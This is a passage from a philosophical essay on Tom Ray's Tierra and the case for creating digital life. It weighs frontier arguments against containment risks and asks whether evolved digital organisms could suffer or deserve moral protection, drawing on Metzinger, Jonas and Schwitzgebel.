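In *Narratives of Artificial Life*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles writes that scientists outside the field often responded to artificial life with "this is all very interesting, but what good is it?" Researchers in the field joked that it was a solution in search of a problem.

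Ray thought people who asked how to steer evolution towards useful software were taking too narrow a view. He listed "applications" that evolution on Earth had already provided, including rice, pigs, silk moths and penicillin mould. People found these organisms in the wild and saw a use for them, without having set out to produce them.

Ray argued that breeding can only improve what already exists. Farmers know how to turn poor wild corn into high-yielding corn, but nobody knows how to breed algae into corn. A person who had seen only algae could not imagine corn, and even with a complete description of it would not know how to get there from algae. Ray pictured biologists from Earth landing on a planet just as its own Cambrian explosion began, with a list of useful organisms. They could probably do nothing to make a listed organism such as the pig evolve sooner, and meddling would probably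 slow everything down.

So Ray proposed letting the organisms run wild and sending in naturalists to describe what they found. Now and then a naturalist would notice something useful, capture it and breed it. Software companies were always looking for a new kind of program that everyone would want, and Ray took this to mean that such programs existed but nobody had thought of them yet.

Ray tentatively expected programs that were good at finding their way around networks. He ruled out accounting software, because evolved code is unsuited to work that needs exact answers, and favoured jobs like a guard dog's, where the owner can test the behaviour without inspecting the brain. He doubted that the reserve would yield software for controlling robots or recognising speech, because its organisms would never encounter the relevant information. He wrote that nobody could conceive of where digital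 evolution would lead beyond that, and that people's support would depend on their "faith" in evolution until the first harvest.

This is a good answer to the objection that a project with no foreseeable product will have no product. But Ray drew up his list by looking back over four billion years and picking out what people now farm or keep. Smallpox and potato blight evolved just as freely, and they would have been as hard to foresee as corn.

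### From free land to endless science

The idea that frontiers are good for people is older than computers. In 1893, the historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued in a Chicago talk, "The Significance of the Frontier in American History", that the frontier had made the country what it was. The 1890 census had found that the United States no longer had a continuous frontier of settlement. As Bunk's *Space Isn't the Final Frontier* summarises the theory, European men who claimed cheap land, tamed it and organised to fight its former inhabitants became strong, individualistic and democratic, and their values spread back east. Turner was explaining the past, but he left his listeners worried about what would happen now that the land had run out.

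In July 1945, the engineer Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research office, proposed science as the new frontier. In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his report to President Truman, he noted that the government had once opened the seas to clipper ships and given land to pioneers. Those frontiers had mostly gone, he wrote, but the frontier of science remained. Bush wanted public money to pay for basic research, which scientists do without a practical end in view. He argued that it would lead to new medicines, industries and weapons, though nobody could predict which research would produce them. The report helped bring about the National Science Foundation, which Congress created in 1950.

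Bush's argument is about many projects taken together. Most basic research has no spectacular result, but a few discoveries can repay the cost of all the rest. This works because a failed project, such as a study of moulds that finds nothing, usually loses the public only the money spent on it. Bush knew that research could have larger consequences. He dated the report 5 July 1945, eleven days before the first test of the atomic bomb, and his office had overseen the bomb project in its early years.

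Artificial life inherited the frontier metaphor and some of the funding that came with it. In *Silicon Second Nature*, the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich describes his fieldwork in the 1990s at the Santa Fe Institute, where much of the American field gathered. The institute's funders included the National Science Foundation. Helmreich found that people presented artificial life to funders and the public as "frontier science". This encouraged a story about lone pioneers that left out much of the earlier work in other countries.

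Helmreich thinks the metaphor also left out other people. The institute named its computers after local Native American tribes and pueblos and decorated its offices with their designs, but no Native Americans worked there. He argues that the untouched nature that drew many scientists to New Mexico was an invention of white city-dwellers who imagined the land without its inhabitants.

Creating digital life could still be a good project even if the frontier is a bad metaphor for it. But the metaphor's weakness suggests checking whether the place where digital life would be created is empty. The memory of a sealed computer is empty when an experiment starts, apart from what the experimenter puts there, while an open network is already full of other people's machines, work and records. *Home On Lagrange* (Wood, 2023) similarly criticizes speakers who compare outer space to the American frontier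 to make it seem familiar, because the comparison suggests similarities that don't hold.

Some of the researchers were wary of their own work. Older ones told Helmreich cautionary tales such as *Frankenstein*, and many younger ones worried that armies and credit-card companies would misuse their techniques.

### Whether past frontiers show that this one will pay

People who argue that exploration is worthwhile usually cite successes such as electricity, antibiotics and the internet. They seldom mention the Darien scheme, in which Scotland tried to found a colony in Panama in 1698 and lost about 2,000 settlers and much of its capital. They also tend to leave out leaded petrol, which damaged children's brains for decades before governments banned it.

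This is selection bias, the error of judging a group by members picked for their success. Suppose a country backs 100 ventures and 10 succeed. If its histories describe all 10 successes but only 5 of the 90 failures, a reader will think exploration succeeds two times in three, when the real rate is one in ten.

Supporters can reply that one in ten may be enough, since one penicillin makes up for many useless moulds. This is right as long as the failures are small, but some are not, and a single disaster can outweigh many successes.

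The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this point in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, but Bostrom attributes this mostly to luck, because they cannot put a ball back and have no general policy of looking before they draw. If it had been possible to make a nuclear weapon from sand in a kitchen oven, nobody would have known until someone worked out the physics.

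The record of past inventions is weaker evidence about the risk of new ones than it looks. If an earlier invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. Anyone who looks back therefore sees only inventions that humanity survived, whether the odds of survival were good or terrible.

Bostrom also considers technologies whose makers overlook a hidden danger. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium they had assumed was inert added to the explosion. Fallout reached Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

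Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventing dangerous acts and at solving problems that need global cooperation. This is open to doubt, partly because his urn metaphor treats each invention as a separate draw, although some inventions, such as vaccines, protect people from others. The remedies he discusses, such as very intrusive surveillance, could also do terrible harm. And nobody has shown that digital life is a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. But the frontier argument relies on people not knowing what they will find, so its supporters can't also assume that digital life will be beneficial.

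The claim that past frontiers brought benefits also leaves out who received them. On Turner's frontier, settlers gained land that Native Americans lost. The Niskanen Center's *Revalorizing the frontier* concedes that the old stories omitted "important and inconvenient truths", but defends the courage, curiosity and ingenuity that frontier life developed. One can admire these qualities in the settlers and still deny that they compensated Native Americans for their losses.

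Ray's reserve does fairly well in this comparison. Ray explained in his *Network Tierra FAQ* that the organisms could live only on computers whose owners had chosen to install the Tierra software. Anyone who releases a replicator without such limits gets the credit for the discovery but leaves strangers with much of the risk.

### Whether exploring is human nature

Some people think exploration needs no defence. *Great Winds from the Sky* (2022), an essay on the deep-space website Centauri Dreams, asks "Do we need to justify pushing our limits?" and describes the urge to explore as "embedded in our species".

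The philosopher James Schwartz has written a series of papers, *Myth-Free Space Advocacy*, about bad arguments for going into space. *Myth-free space advocacy part I* (Schwartz 2017) distinguishes three things that people might mean by an innate drive to explore. One is that exploring is humanity's destiny, a claim for which Schwartz finds no rational basis. Another is that all human cultures explore, but some have not encouraged it, and those that did explore usually did so for other reasons, such as trade or land.

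Or they might mean that the drive is genetic. The best-known candidate is a variant of a dopamine receptor gene that is more common in some populations whose ancestors migrated long distances. Schwartz replies that the limited evidence suggests natural selection favoured such genes after people had migrated. If so, the genes probably did not cause the migration.

Even a real drive to explore would not by itself justify exploring. People are also inclined to take revenge and to distrust strangers, but these inclinations don't make revenge or distrust right. Getting from "we are inclined to explore" to "we should explore" requires another premise, perhaps that people should do whatever comes naturally to them. But caution comes naturally too, so that premise would also support holding back.

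The inclination to explore can still matter to the decision. If people love exploring, they benefit from doing it and would be unhappy if it were forbidden. These are ordinary benefits and harms, and they don't favour digital life in particular, since a curious person could spend a lifetime studying the deep sea, number theory or digital organisms that never leave one computer.

### Whether exploring is good in itself

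When the aviator Amelia Earhart disappeared over the Pacific in July 1937, the journalist Walter Lippmann wrote that it did not matter whether her flight had been useful. He thought the best things people do are useless in the same way, because people do them out of curiosity or a love of excellence, without weighing what they might lose. Philosophers would say that Lippmann saw intrinsic value in the flight, or value apart from its results. The Planetary Society (2025) discussed this distinction between usefulness and intrinsic value in an interview with the philosopher Rebecca Lowe about space activity.

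This is the most attractive support for the frontier argument, since few people want a world in which everything needs a commercial justification. But an activity isn't valuable just because it is unexplored. Nobody has written down most thousand-digit numbers, and chemists haven't made every possible poison, but neither fact is a reason to do so. There are countless unexplored possibilities, so people need some reason besides novelty to choose among them.

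Exploration is more plausibly good because it produces knowledge worth having. The philosopher Schwartz defends space exploration on this ground. In a book published around the time of an interview in The Planetary Society's *Our Moral Obligation to Explore Space* (2020), Schwartz argued that scientific knowledge is valuable both for itself and for its uses. Digital evolution could have the same kind of value, because it may show which features of life could have been otherwise. Biologists shouldn't have to promise a practical use before evolving programs, just as physicists don't have to promise one before studying neutrinos.

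Something can be good in itself and still do too much harm to be justified. Earhart and her navigator, Fred Noonan, had both agreed to the flight. Lippmann's praise would be harder to accept if they had been carrying passengers who had been misled about where they were going.

### Whether societies decay without a frontier

Robert Zubrin, an engineer who campaigns for the settlement of Mars, shares Turner's worry. In a passage quoted on the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2024), he argues that free societies, apart from "isolated pockets", have existed only during the four centuries of Western expansion. He thinks that now that this frontier has closed, their freedom will be brief unless they open another. Dourado's *Why go to space?* also lists "humanity's need for a frontier" among the reasons to invest in space.

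The economist Matthew Weinzierl (2023) makes an economic version of this argument in *Expanding economic activity in space may offer a solution to secular stagnation*, an article he calls speculative. Secular stagnation is a lasting, self-reinforcing period of slow growth. For example, firms don't invest because they expect little growth, and growth stays low because they don't invest. A frontier in space could give investors something to aim for, and might also encourage individualism and innovation, as he thinks earlier frontiers did.

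The historical evidence for the frontier argument is poor. According to Darwinian Conservatism, Kelly and Zach Weinersmith, who wrote a sceptical book about settling Mars, reply that Turner was wrong. Many cases also count against Zubrin. Russia expanded across Siberia for centuries under the tsars without becoming free, and American settlers took slavery west with them. Switzerland and Denmark have stayed free and grown rich without much of a frontier.

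The end of the Apollo programme provides a rough test of the frontier argument. Nobody went to the Moon for decades after 1972, and The Space Review's *Coping with the closing* describes how space enthusiasts tried to accept the lack of progress. American productivity growth slowed from about 1973, which fits the argument. But people also developed personal computers, the internet and gene sequencing in those decades, so the lack of progress in space did not stop them exploring elsewhere.

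Even if a society needs a frontier, digital life is an odd choice for one. The settlers Turner described got cheap land and the chance to govern themselves, but a network of evolving programs offers most people neither. It could attract investment, as Weinzierl hopes space will, but so could new medicines or better batteries. A society that kept its digital organisms in the laboratory would still have plenty to explore.

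### Whether anyone can judge a frontier from outside

Ray's career is the best evidence that outsiders judge badly. In the late 1980s, he visited Christopher Langton's artificial life group at Los Alamos to explain his idea. Stephanie Forrest, a computer scientist who was there, later said she had thought the idea was hopeless because Ray knew so little about how computers worked. The group told him computer languages were too brittle to survive random mutation. On 3 January 1990, Ray left Tierra running overnight, and by morning its memory was full of programs he had not written, including parasites. "They never would have believed it unless I had done it," he told Grow by Ginkgo.

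The experts had underestimated digital evolution. Ray then overestimated it by expecting a second Cambrian explosion, which didn't happen. Both mistakes support the premise that people can't foresee what digital life will do.

But if nobody can judge a frontier before entering it, nobody can judge that it is worth entering, so our inability to judge can't be a reason to go in. It counts equally against anyone who is sure how digital life will turn out, whether they expect disaster or wonders.

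The frontier argument also exaggerates how little people know. Ray could not predict what would evolve in his reserve, but he could still check how well it was contained. Tierra's organisms were programs for a computer that existed only as software, so an ordinary machine would treat them as data rather than run them. When an organism's code gave a network address to move to, Tierra replaced it with the nearest address belonging to a participating computer.

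Hans Jonas, the philosopher who thought metabolism set organisms apart from machines, drew a more cautious lesson from ignorance. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), he argued that modern technology had outrun people's ability to predict its effects. When the future of humanity is at stake, he wrote, people should give more weight to a bad forecast than to a good one. He argued that no one has the right to gamble with humanity's existence, even though people may gamble with their own money.

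Jonas also answered those who take evolution as their model. He argued that evolution can survive countless mistakes because it proceeds in small steps and never risks everything at once, whereas technology loses that safety by compressing many small steps into a few enormous ones. Ray admired evolution for what it could create and wanted to see it happen faster, but Jonas would have pointed out that its slowness had kept the mistakes small.

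If every frightening forecast were enough to forbid a project, people could neither act nor refrain from acting, because inaction can have frightening forecasts too. Jonas partly avoided this problem by applying his rule only to the largest stakes and by allowing leaders to take extreme risks to prevent a very great evil, though not to improve a tolerable world. Ray's reserve was an attempt to improve the world, so on Jonas's view it would have been wrong if it had endangered humanity. But his rule gives no reason to forbid the reserve if its containment held.

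### Weighing unknown benefits against unknown harms

A made-up example shows how much depends on the walls. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of anything about digital life. Suppose that a venture has a 10 per cent chance of gaining 100 units of value and a 2 per cent chance of losing 1,000. Otherwise nothing happens. Its expected value, the average result if people took the same gamble many times, is

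0.10 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 10 − 20 = −10.

The gain is five times as likely as the loss, and 98 attempts in 100 do no harm, but the venture's expected value is still negative. Counting only the possible benefits would give an expected value of +10.

Now suppose that people can run the venture as a trial and stop it as soon as harm shows, so that they lose only 10. The expected value becomes

0.10 × 100 − 0.02 × 10 = 10 − 0.2 = +9.8.

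The venture has become worthwhile because people can keep the good results and stop the bad ones early. They know no more about the frontier than before, and the chances of good and bad results are the same.

A person who knows nothing about a frontier has no more reason to expect great benefits than to expect disaster, so unknown harms count as much as unknown benefits. The frontier argument therefore needs a further reason to explore, and the power to stop can provide one.

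Stopping might fail, so the table shows the expected value for different chances that it works, first with the original worst loss of 1,000 and then with a worst loss of 100,000.

| Chance that stopping works | Worst loss 1,000 | Worst loss 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10 | −1,990 |
| 50% | −0.1 | −990.1 |
| 90% | +7.8 | −190.2 |
| 99% | +9.6 | −10.2 |
| 100% | +9.8 | +9.8 |

The greater the possible harm, the more reliably people must be able to stop the trial for it to be worthwhile. With the smaller loss, they must succeed slightly more than half the time, and with the larger one, more than 995 times in 1,000.

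Ray gave his reserve several of the features the example calls for. Owners could switch Tierra off whenever they liked. Ray planned to cap how much each organism could send across the network, and to charge organisms for their traffic if the cap was not enough. Sun Microsystems, a computer company, hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the design.

Other parts of the plan would have made stopping harder. Ray admitted that his monitoring tools would not reveal much to most volunteers, who would lack the time to look closely, so harm could have gone unnoticed. He also wanted the reserve to become a permanent part of the internet if complex organisms began to evolve, which is when they would be hardest to understand and people would be least willing to lose them.

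Ray also drew a comparison with email. He argued that mail programs carry messages from people, who are beyond anyone's control and sometimes malicious, and that the messages do no damage because they are only data. But data is harmless only if no program on the receiving computer runs it. Four years after Ray made this argument, the Melissa virus spread around the world by email because recipients opened documents containing instructions that their word processors carried out.

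### What caution costs

A defender of exploration can use the same reasoning to argue that refusing to explore also does unknown harm. If nobody had studied moulds, people would have gone on dying of infected cuts without knowing that a discovery could have saved them. That ignorance makes the harm of caution easy to overlook. With digital life, the missing discovery might be how to contain evolving programs, which people would badly need to know if someone careless released one.

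People can also reduce their ignorance by running small, confined experiments and observing the results. A critic who demands proof of safety before any experiment is asking for evidence that only experiments can provide.

I can extend the illustration to this case by pricing the information.

Suppose a confined trial lowers the expected value by 1 and reliably shows what a full release would do. People would then go ahead only in the good case, and the expected value would be 0.10 × 100 − 1 = +9, compared with −10 for releasing without a trial and 0 for doing nothing. But if the trial misses half of the harmful cases, the expected value falls to 10 − 10 − 1 = −1.

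A trial of digital organisms could easily miss some risks. Which organisms evolve depends on the rules of their world, and organisms on a network would face different pressures from those on a single computer. Good behaviour in a small trial therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a larger one, so each increase in size needs its own safeguards.

Usefulness also conflicts with confinement. Ray expected his organisms to be bad at recognising speech because they would never encounter any. To breed programs for work in the outside world, people would have to expose them to more of it, and each new connection would give them another possible way to escape.

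In some fields, even a small, sealed trial may be too risky. Many biologists believe this about mirror life, meaning bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. A computer is easier to seal than a laboratory full of microbes, and an operator can cut its power. The frontier argument therefore supports creating digital organisms and letting them evolve, as long as they stay confined, someone competent is watching, and the operators are able and willing to stop. It doesn't support releasing them, because there would then be no limit on the possible loss.

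The calculation counts only harm to people outside the computer. Confinement would not protect organisms that could suffer, and many generations might suffer before an operator noticed.

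## What creators would owe to digital organisms

If digital organisms had moral status, their makers could wrong them just by running an experiment, however well contained. That might be a reason to change the experiment or not run it.

### What could give a program moral status

According to sentientism, a being has moral status if and only if it is sentient, meaning that some of its experiences feel good or bad to it. The view's slogan comes from Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. On this view, consciousness alone is not enough for moral status. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) illustrates this with the philosopher David Chalmers's example of a "Vulcan", a conscious being that perceives and thinks but never feels pleasure or pain. Sentientists hold that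 nothing anyone does could be good or bad for a Vulcan, though Chalmers thinks such a being would still matter.

Other philosophers base moral status on goals. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that the debate about sentience has hidden a more direct route to moral status for AI systems. It cites a 2024 report by Robert Long and colleagues, who suggested that "robust agency" might be enough for moral status even without consciousness, but called this more controversial. Biocentrists go furthest, holding that every living thing, including plants and bacteria, matters for its own sake.

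These views give different verdicts on the five-line program and on an evolved organism as clever as a person.

| Ground of moral status | The five-line program | An evolved, intelligent organism |
|---|---|---|
| Being alive | Qualifies if life needs only Darwinian evolution and not chemistry | Qualifies on the same condition |
| Having goals or interests | Has no plans or preferences, so it qualifies only if a purpose acquired through selection is enough | Qualifies if it plans and pursues ends of its own |
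| Being sentient | Almost certainly does not qualify | Unknown, because intelligence doesn't show that it feels anything |

Even a capacity for painful sensations may not be enough to give creators duties to a digital organism. *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* imagines a being that has the sensation people call pain but cannot mind it. On this account, causing the sensation would not harm the being, because what matters is its attitude towards the sensation, such as wanting it to stop.

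### Valuing life that feels nothing

Most people would give the five-line program no moral status, but environmental ethicists who value plants for their own sake have more trouble explaining why. The philosopher Paul Taylor set out a life-centred ethics in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981). *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) explains that, on this kind of view, each organism pursues its own good in its own way, and people can harm it even if it feels nothing.

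Critics reply that a heat-seeking missile also has a goal, and that a car needs oil just as a plant needs water. *Paul Taylor*, a set of university notes, gives the biocentrist's answer that the car's need for oil is really its owner's.

That answer works for cars but not for evolved programs. The programmer wrote "wait 6" in the five-line program. Nobody asked for "wait 1", and it serves no owner's purpose. It spread because programs that had it left more copies, much as deep roots spread among plants in dry soil.

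The philosopher John Basl turned this kind of problem into a dilemma in a 2019 book, which Dunnington reviews in *The Death of the Ethic of Life*. A heart's purpose is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because selection favoured hearts for pumping. Selection can likewise give a weed the purpose of surviving and reproducing, which makes weedkiller bad for it. But people also select corkscrews for a purpose, so biocentrists must either deny that weeds have a welfare or accept that corkscrews have moral status. Basl concludes that a thing can have a welfare without mattering morally.

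Dunnington notes that a religious biocentrist can exclude digital organisms by saying that only purposes given by God count. Others might say that life has value only in the wild, free from human interference. That would exclude most digital organisms, though perhaps not those in Ray's reserve.

Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, give biocentrists a better example than weeds. People take antibiotics without mourning the bacteria, but they would be more reluctant to wipe out microbes on another planet. The microbes' scientific value may explain this reluctance. But if wiping them out would also destroy something unique, complex and remarkable, a digital ecosystem could deserve protection for the same reason.

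This reasoning supports protecting the ecosystem's uniqueness rather than each organism in it. An operator would have a reason to save a copy before switching the machine off, which takes little effort. But the reasoning doesn't count against creating digital life, since a person who values remarkable living things should be glad to have more of them.

### Made of software, and made by us

Witkowski, who studies artificial life, and Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, argue mainly against the assumption that software could never have rights. They point out that most theories base moral status on a being's mental and social life rather than on what it is made of. They add that very different systems can probably support the same mental and social abilities, just as a computer can calculate pi by different methods. If an artificial being had the abilities that give people their moral status, its material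 would be no reason to treat it worse.

The comparison with pi is weakest when applied to feeling. Any method that yields the right digits has calculated pi, but people disagree about whether software that does everything a feeling creature does would feel anything. Computational functionalists think the right computations are enough for consciousness, while biological naturalists think consciousness depends on biology. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel don't claim to settle this. They show what would follow if a digital organism had such abilities, without showing that one ever will.

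In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argued that people would owe more to such beings they created than to human strangers, rather than being free to do as they like with them. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel argue that this is because the creator is responsible for the being's existence, and the being is vulnerable and dependent without having agreed to be. Parents have this relationship with their children, as do owners with their pets.

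A zookeeper is a closer match than either comparison for someone who starts an evolving population, because a zookeeper's duties come from controlling the animals' surroundings and not from being their ancestor. Parents know their children and have little say over their great-great-grandchildren, whereas an operator might never look at any single organism but controls the world they all live in. The operator sets the mutation rate and the size of the memory, and can stop everything at any time. If the operator's duties also come from this control, someone who released digital organisms would give up the means of looking after them but would still be to blame for releasing them.

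Witkowski and Schwitzgebel also recommend designing artificial beings so that people react to them appropriately, and don't fall in love with a program that has no moral standing or ignore one that does. With digital organisms, the main danger is neglect, because an organism that appears on screen as a coloured square is unlikely to move anyone to pity, whatever is happening to it.

### An early call for research

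Two decades earlier, Thiel, Bergmann and Grey, in *A Case for Investigating the Ethics of Artificial Life* (2003), complained that hardly anyone was studying such questions. A well-known list of open problems in artificial life had included the need for ethical principles, but it focused mostly on what the research might do to people and the natural world. Thiel and colleagues asked whether researchers should create organisms capable of suffering, in worlds where some of them can be expected to suffer.

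Thiel and colleagues traced the question of what creators owe their creatures through the Book of Job, *Paradise Lost* and *Frankenstein*. In each, a creature confronts the creator who has exposed it to needless suffering. Believers have long answered that a rich world with free creatures must contain some evil. Thiel and colleagues noted that artificial life might let people test this defence by building worlds and seeing whether the good can exist without the bad. But both sides of the dispute agree that a creator should at least minimise suffering.

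Thiel and colleagues also suggested that if digital organisms turned out to matter, ethics committees should review experiments on them, as they do for animals. Under the rules for animal research, scientists should replace animals with models where they can, but Thiel and colleagues noted that a good enough model might itself come to deserve protection. They suggested that if digital organisms did not yet matter, ethicists should keep a "watching brief" and review the field from time to time.

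A watching brief is reasonable for programs as simple as those in Tierra. It works only if someone notices when the organisms change.

### How evolution could produce suffering

Natural selection discards much of what it produces. Once copies of the five-line program fill the memory's 1,000 places, they make about 1,000 more in each cycle, and the machine has to delete about as many. After a million cycles, it has deleted about a billion programs. Nobody needs to mourn them, because programs this simple almost certainly feel nothing.

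The worry is that evolution might add suffering. An organism that detects damage and stops everything else to escape it will often leave more offspring than one that doesn't. In animals, pain prompts this response, partly by being impossible to ignore, which is why a broken ankle keeps hurting long after the injury has been noticed. Selection favours whatever spreads genes, however unpleasant it is for the animal. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls animal evolution the first "explosion" of suffering and fears that machines could bring about another.

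Digital evolution could also be very fast. Suppose a steady population of 1,000 organisms, each living for one second, evolves the capacity to suffer just after the operator goes home. When the operator returns ten hours later, 36 million of them will have lived and died. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that the problem would be worse because people could not reliably assess such experiences.

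Two steps in this argument are uncertain. A signal can make an organism flee without feeling like anything, as a smoke detector can set off sprinklers without being afraid. And selection can favour pleasure as well as pain, since both can steer behaviour. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a model in which evolution tends to produce more suffering than enjoyment. In 2019 Ng and Zach Groff found an error in it, and the corrected model left open which predominates. So evolution doesn't guarantee that digital organisms would have either good lives or bad ones.

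### Metzinger's moratorium

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, thinks the danger is serious enough to justify a worldwide ban until 2050 on all research that aims at "synthetic phenomenology", his term for conscious experience in artificial systems, or that knowingly risks producing it. He argues that people should not risk a dramatic and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or of what suffering would be in a machine, so nobody can calculate the risk. He concludes that it is unethical to run incalculable risks of that size.

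Metzinger also wants funding for research into suffering, and would let its results shorten or extend the ban. He admits that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might create it for the first time.

The ban would probably not affect anyone running Tierra, since nobody has good reason to think that programs a few dozen instructions long are conscious. It could affect an attempt to set off the digital Cambrian explosion that Ray hoped for, because such an explosion might produce something like a nervous system.

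In *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, Krzanowski (2024) objects that Metzinger makes a category error by applying what is true of existing animals to imaginary machines, and then demanding real action on behalf of those machines. Krzanowski is right that nobody has evidence of a suffering machine. But Metzinger's argument requires only that some conscious machines might suffer, and he describes several kinds that would not. People also have to make rules about a dangerous thing before it exists if the rules are to prevent it.

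McClelland's objection is more damaging. A ban on systems that might be conscious has to separate them from systems that certainly are not, and experts disagree about where that boundary lies. Some are confident that present-day language models are not conscious, while others are unsure. Experts would disagree about digital organisms too. A panpsychist, who thinks consciousness is everywhere, could not rule out consciousness even in the five-line program.

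Others point to the good lives that a ban would prevent. In an open review of Krzanowski's paper on the website Qeios (2024), a reader remarked that Metzinger's argument would also require a massive cut in the human population, since people suffer and keep having children who will suffer. Metzinger assumes that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. In *The problem of artificial suffering*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mlsbt (2021) thinks the argument survives without this assumption. It can do so only if digital lives are likely to be bad on balance or little would be lost by waiting.

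Parents, however, know a great deal about what makes a child's life go well, while nobody knows what makes a digital organism's life go well. A temporary ban would also postpone good digital lives rather than rule them out. If people learned by 2050 how to make happy digital organisms, they could start then. The delay would still have a downside, especially if the banned research would have helped people who are alive now.

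### Designing organisms that cannot suffer

A ban would be unnecessary if people could build digital organisms that were unable to suffer. Metzinger proposes four conditions that any suffering being must meet:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own.
- Some of its states have negative value for it, as when it wants an experience to end.
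- It experiences those states as simply real and cannot stand back from them.

Blocking any one of these would prevent suffering. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) calls this his key practical insight.

McClelland would concentrate on the third condition because people can study it without solving the problem of consciousness. For example, nobody knows for certain what sharks experience, but their eyes can't tell colours apart, so they don't experience colour. Similarly, a machine with no states that would feel good or bad if they were conscious can't be sentient, even if the machine is conscious. McClelland proposes that people avoid building machines with such states.

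Preventing suffering by design is promising for machines that people build, but much less so for organisms that evolve. A programmer can leave out anything resembling pain, but if a pain-like signal helps organisms survive, it may evolve again. Safeguards can also disappear. Metzinger discusses a machine that would recognise its bad states as only representations and so not suffer from them, but this would take extra computing. He thinks this extra computing explains why such minds have rarely evolved in nature. A digital organism that lost the safeguard would save processor time and copy itself faster.

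A breeder could keep removing organisms that developed a state of suffering, if someone knew how to recognise it. Otherwise, the surest way to keep evolved organisms from suffering is to keep them very simple, which would also rule out most of what enthusiasts for digital life hope for.

### Acting without knowing

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as still largely hypothetical, so there is time to decide what to do about doubtful cases. The philosopher Jonathan Birch recommends proportionate precautions wherever the chance of sentience would be "irresponsible to ignore". Similar reasoning helped bring octopuses and crabs under British animal welfare law in 2022. McClelland replies that estimates of a machine's chance of sentience are too uncertain for anyone to say with confidence which machines pass that threshold.

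In *When Should We Protect AI?*, Mikeda (2026) tries to make precaution workable by matching duties to the strength of the evidence. She assesses five things separately: consciousness, good and bad feelings, awareness of one's own thinking, a continuing sense of self, and agency. If the evidence is weak, creators would owe little more than keeping records and avoiding gratuitous harm. Strong evidence for several of the five would require something like consent before anyone altered the system, and protection against erasure.

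Mikeda offers two ways of combining the evidence, and they can give different results for digital organisms. An organism might seek out free memory, plan its moves and repair itself, but show no sign of consciousness. The first method counts the evidence, so the organism's agency would qualify it for some basic protection. The second requires signs of consciousness before anything else counts, so the organism would get none. A sentientist should prefer the second method, and someone who thinks agency is enough for moral status should prefer the first.

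Digital organisms avoid one problem with language models. A chatbot that describes its pain may only be repeating what people have written, so Mikeda gives little weight to behaviour unless the system's internal structure supports it. An organism that evolved in a sealed memory has never read about pain, so if it behaved as though it were hurt, it would not be imitating anyone. But it also couldn't describe its experiences, and people might not recognise its distress.

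### Consent and deletion

No one can consent to being created. If that alone made creation wrong, it would be wrong to have children. But because a digital organism can't consent, its creators bear the whole responsibility for the risk. Metzinger distinguishes between taking a risk oneself and imposing it on beings who might not accept it, and creating a digital organism would always impose the risk on the organism.

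If creators sought a digital organism's approval afterwards by asking whether it was glad to exist, evolution would make the answer hard to trust. Metzinger argues that selection has given animals and people a drive to go on living even when this is not in their interest. Digital organisms with such a drive would tend to outlast those without it, whether or not their lives were any good, so the drive is poor evidence that a life is worth living.

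*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) asks whether destroying an AI system that had moral status would be like killing an animal. Unlike an animal, software can be saved and restarted later. If the operator restarts a saved copy, deletion is more like a long anaesthetic than a death, but the copy does the organism no good if nobody ever restarts it.

Harming a digital organism might also seem to matter less if many copies of it survive. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel find this idea troubling because people could extend it to human workers who are easy to replace. Mikeda treats every running copy as a separate subject. That seems right for suffering, since a creature in pain is no better off because its copy is comfortable. It is less obvious for death, since a surviving copy keeps the same memories and plans.

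But the machine does most of the deleting. Once memory is full, a new organism can be born only if another is removed, so evolution can't continue without deletion. A strict duty never to delete sentient organisms would therefore forbid evolving them in a finite memory. A weaker duty to give them good lives and painless deaths would permit it, just as many people think it permissible to raise animals for slaughter if they live well. If the organisms were suffering with no prospect of relief, the weaker duty would require the operator to stop the program at once.

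### Playing God

Some critics say that people who create life are playing God. Owe and colleagues list this complaint alongside the charges that creating life is unnatural and shows hubris, but these are different objections.

The religious form of the objection is that only God may create life, so people who do it trespass even if nothing goes wrong. People who don't believe in God have no reason to accept this, and believers need not accept it either. Those who do would have to explain why breeding a new kind of wheat is permissible but breeding computer programs is not, and whether a program counts as life in the sense their tradition holds sacred. A believer who thinks that only God can give life may conclude that digital organisms are not alive, and so that making them does not trespass on God's role.

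The description is also accurate in one sense. *How to be a god*, a set of slides by a designer of virtual worlds, argues that whoever controls the physics of a world is the god of that world, though not of this one. If so, a person who runs a world of digital organisms is already in the position of the God Job complained about. That is a reason to be a better god than the one in the story, but it doesn't by itself rule out running such a world.

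The secular objection is that people overestimate how well they can foresee and control what they make. Evidence can count for or against this claim, and Ray's career offers some support for it, since he and the experts both misjudged what his programs would do. But people also misjudge bridges and medicines, and they respond by testing them and leaving a margin for error. The charge of hubris is strongest when a mistake would be hard to notice or undo. Suffering inside a computer would be hard to notice, and no one could undo it for the organisms that had already lived.

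## What evolutionary theory predicts about digital organisms and their makers

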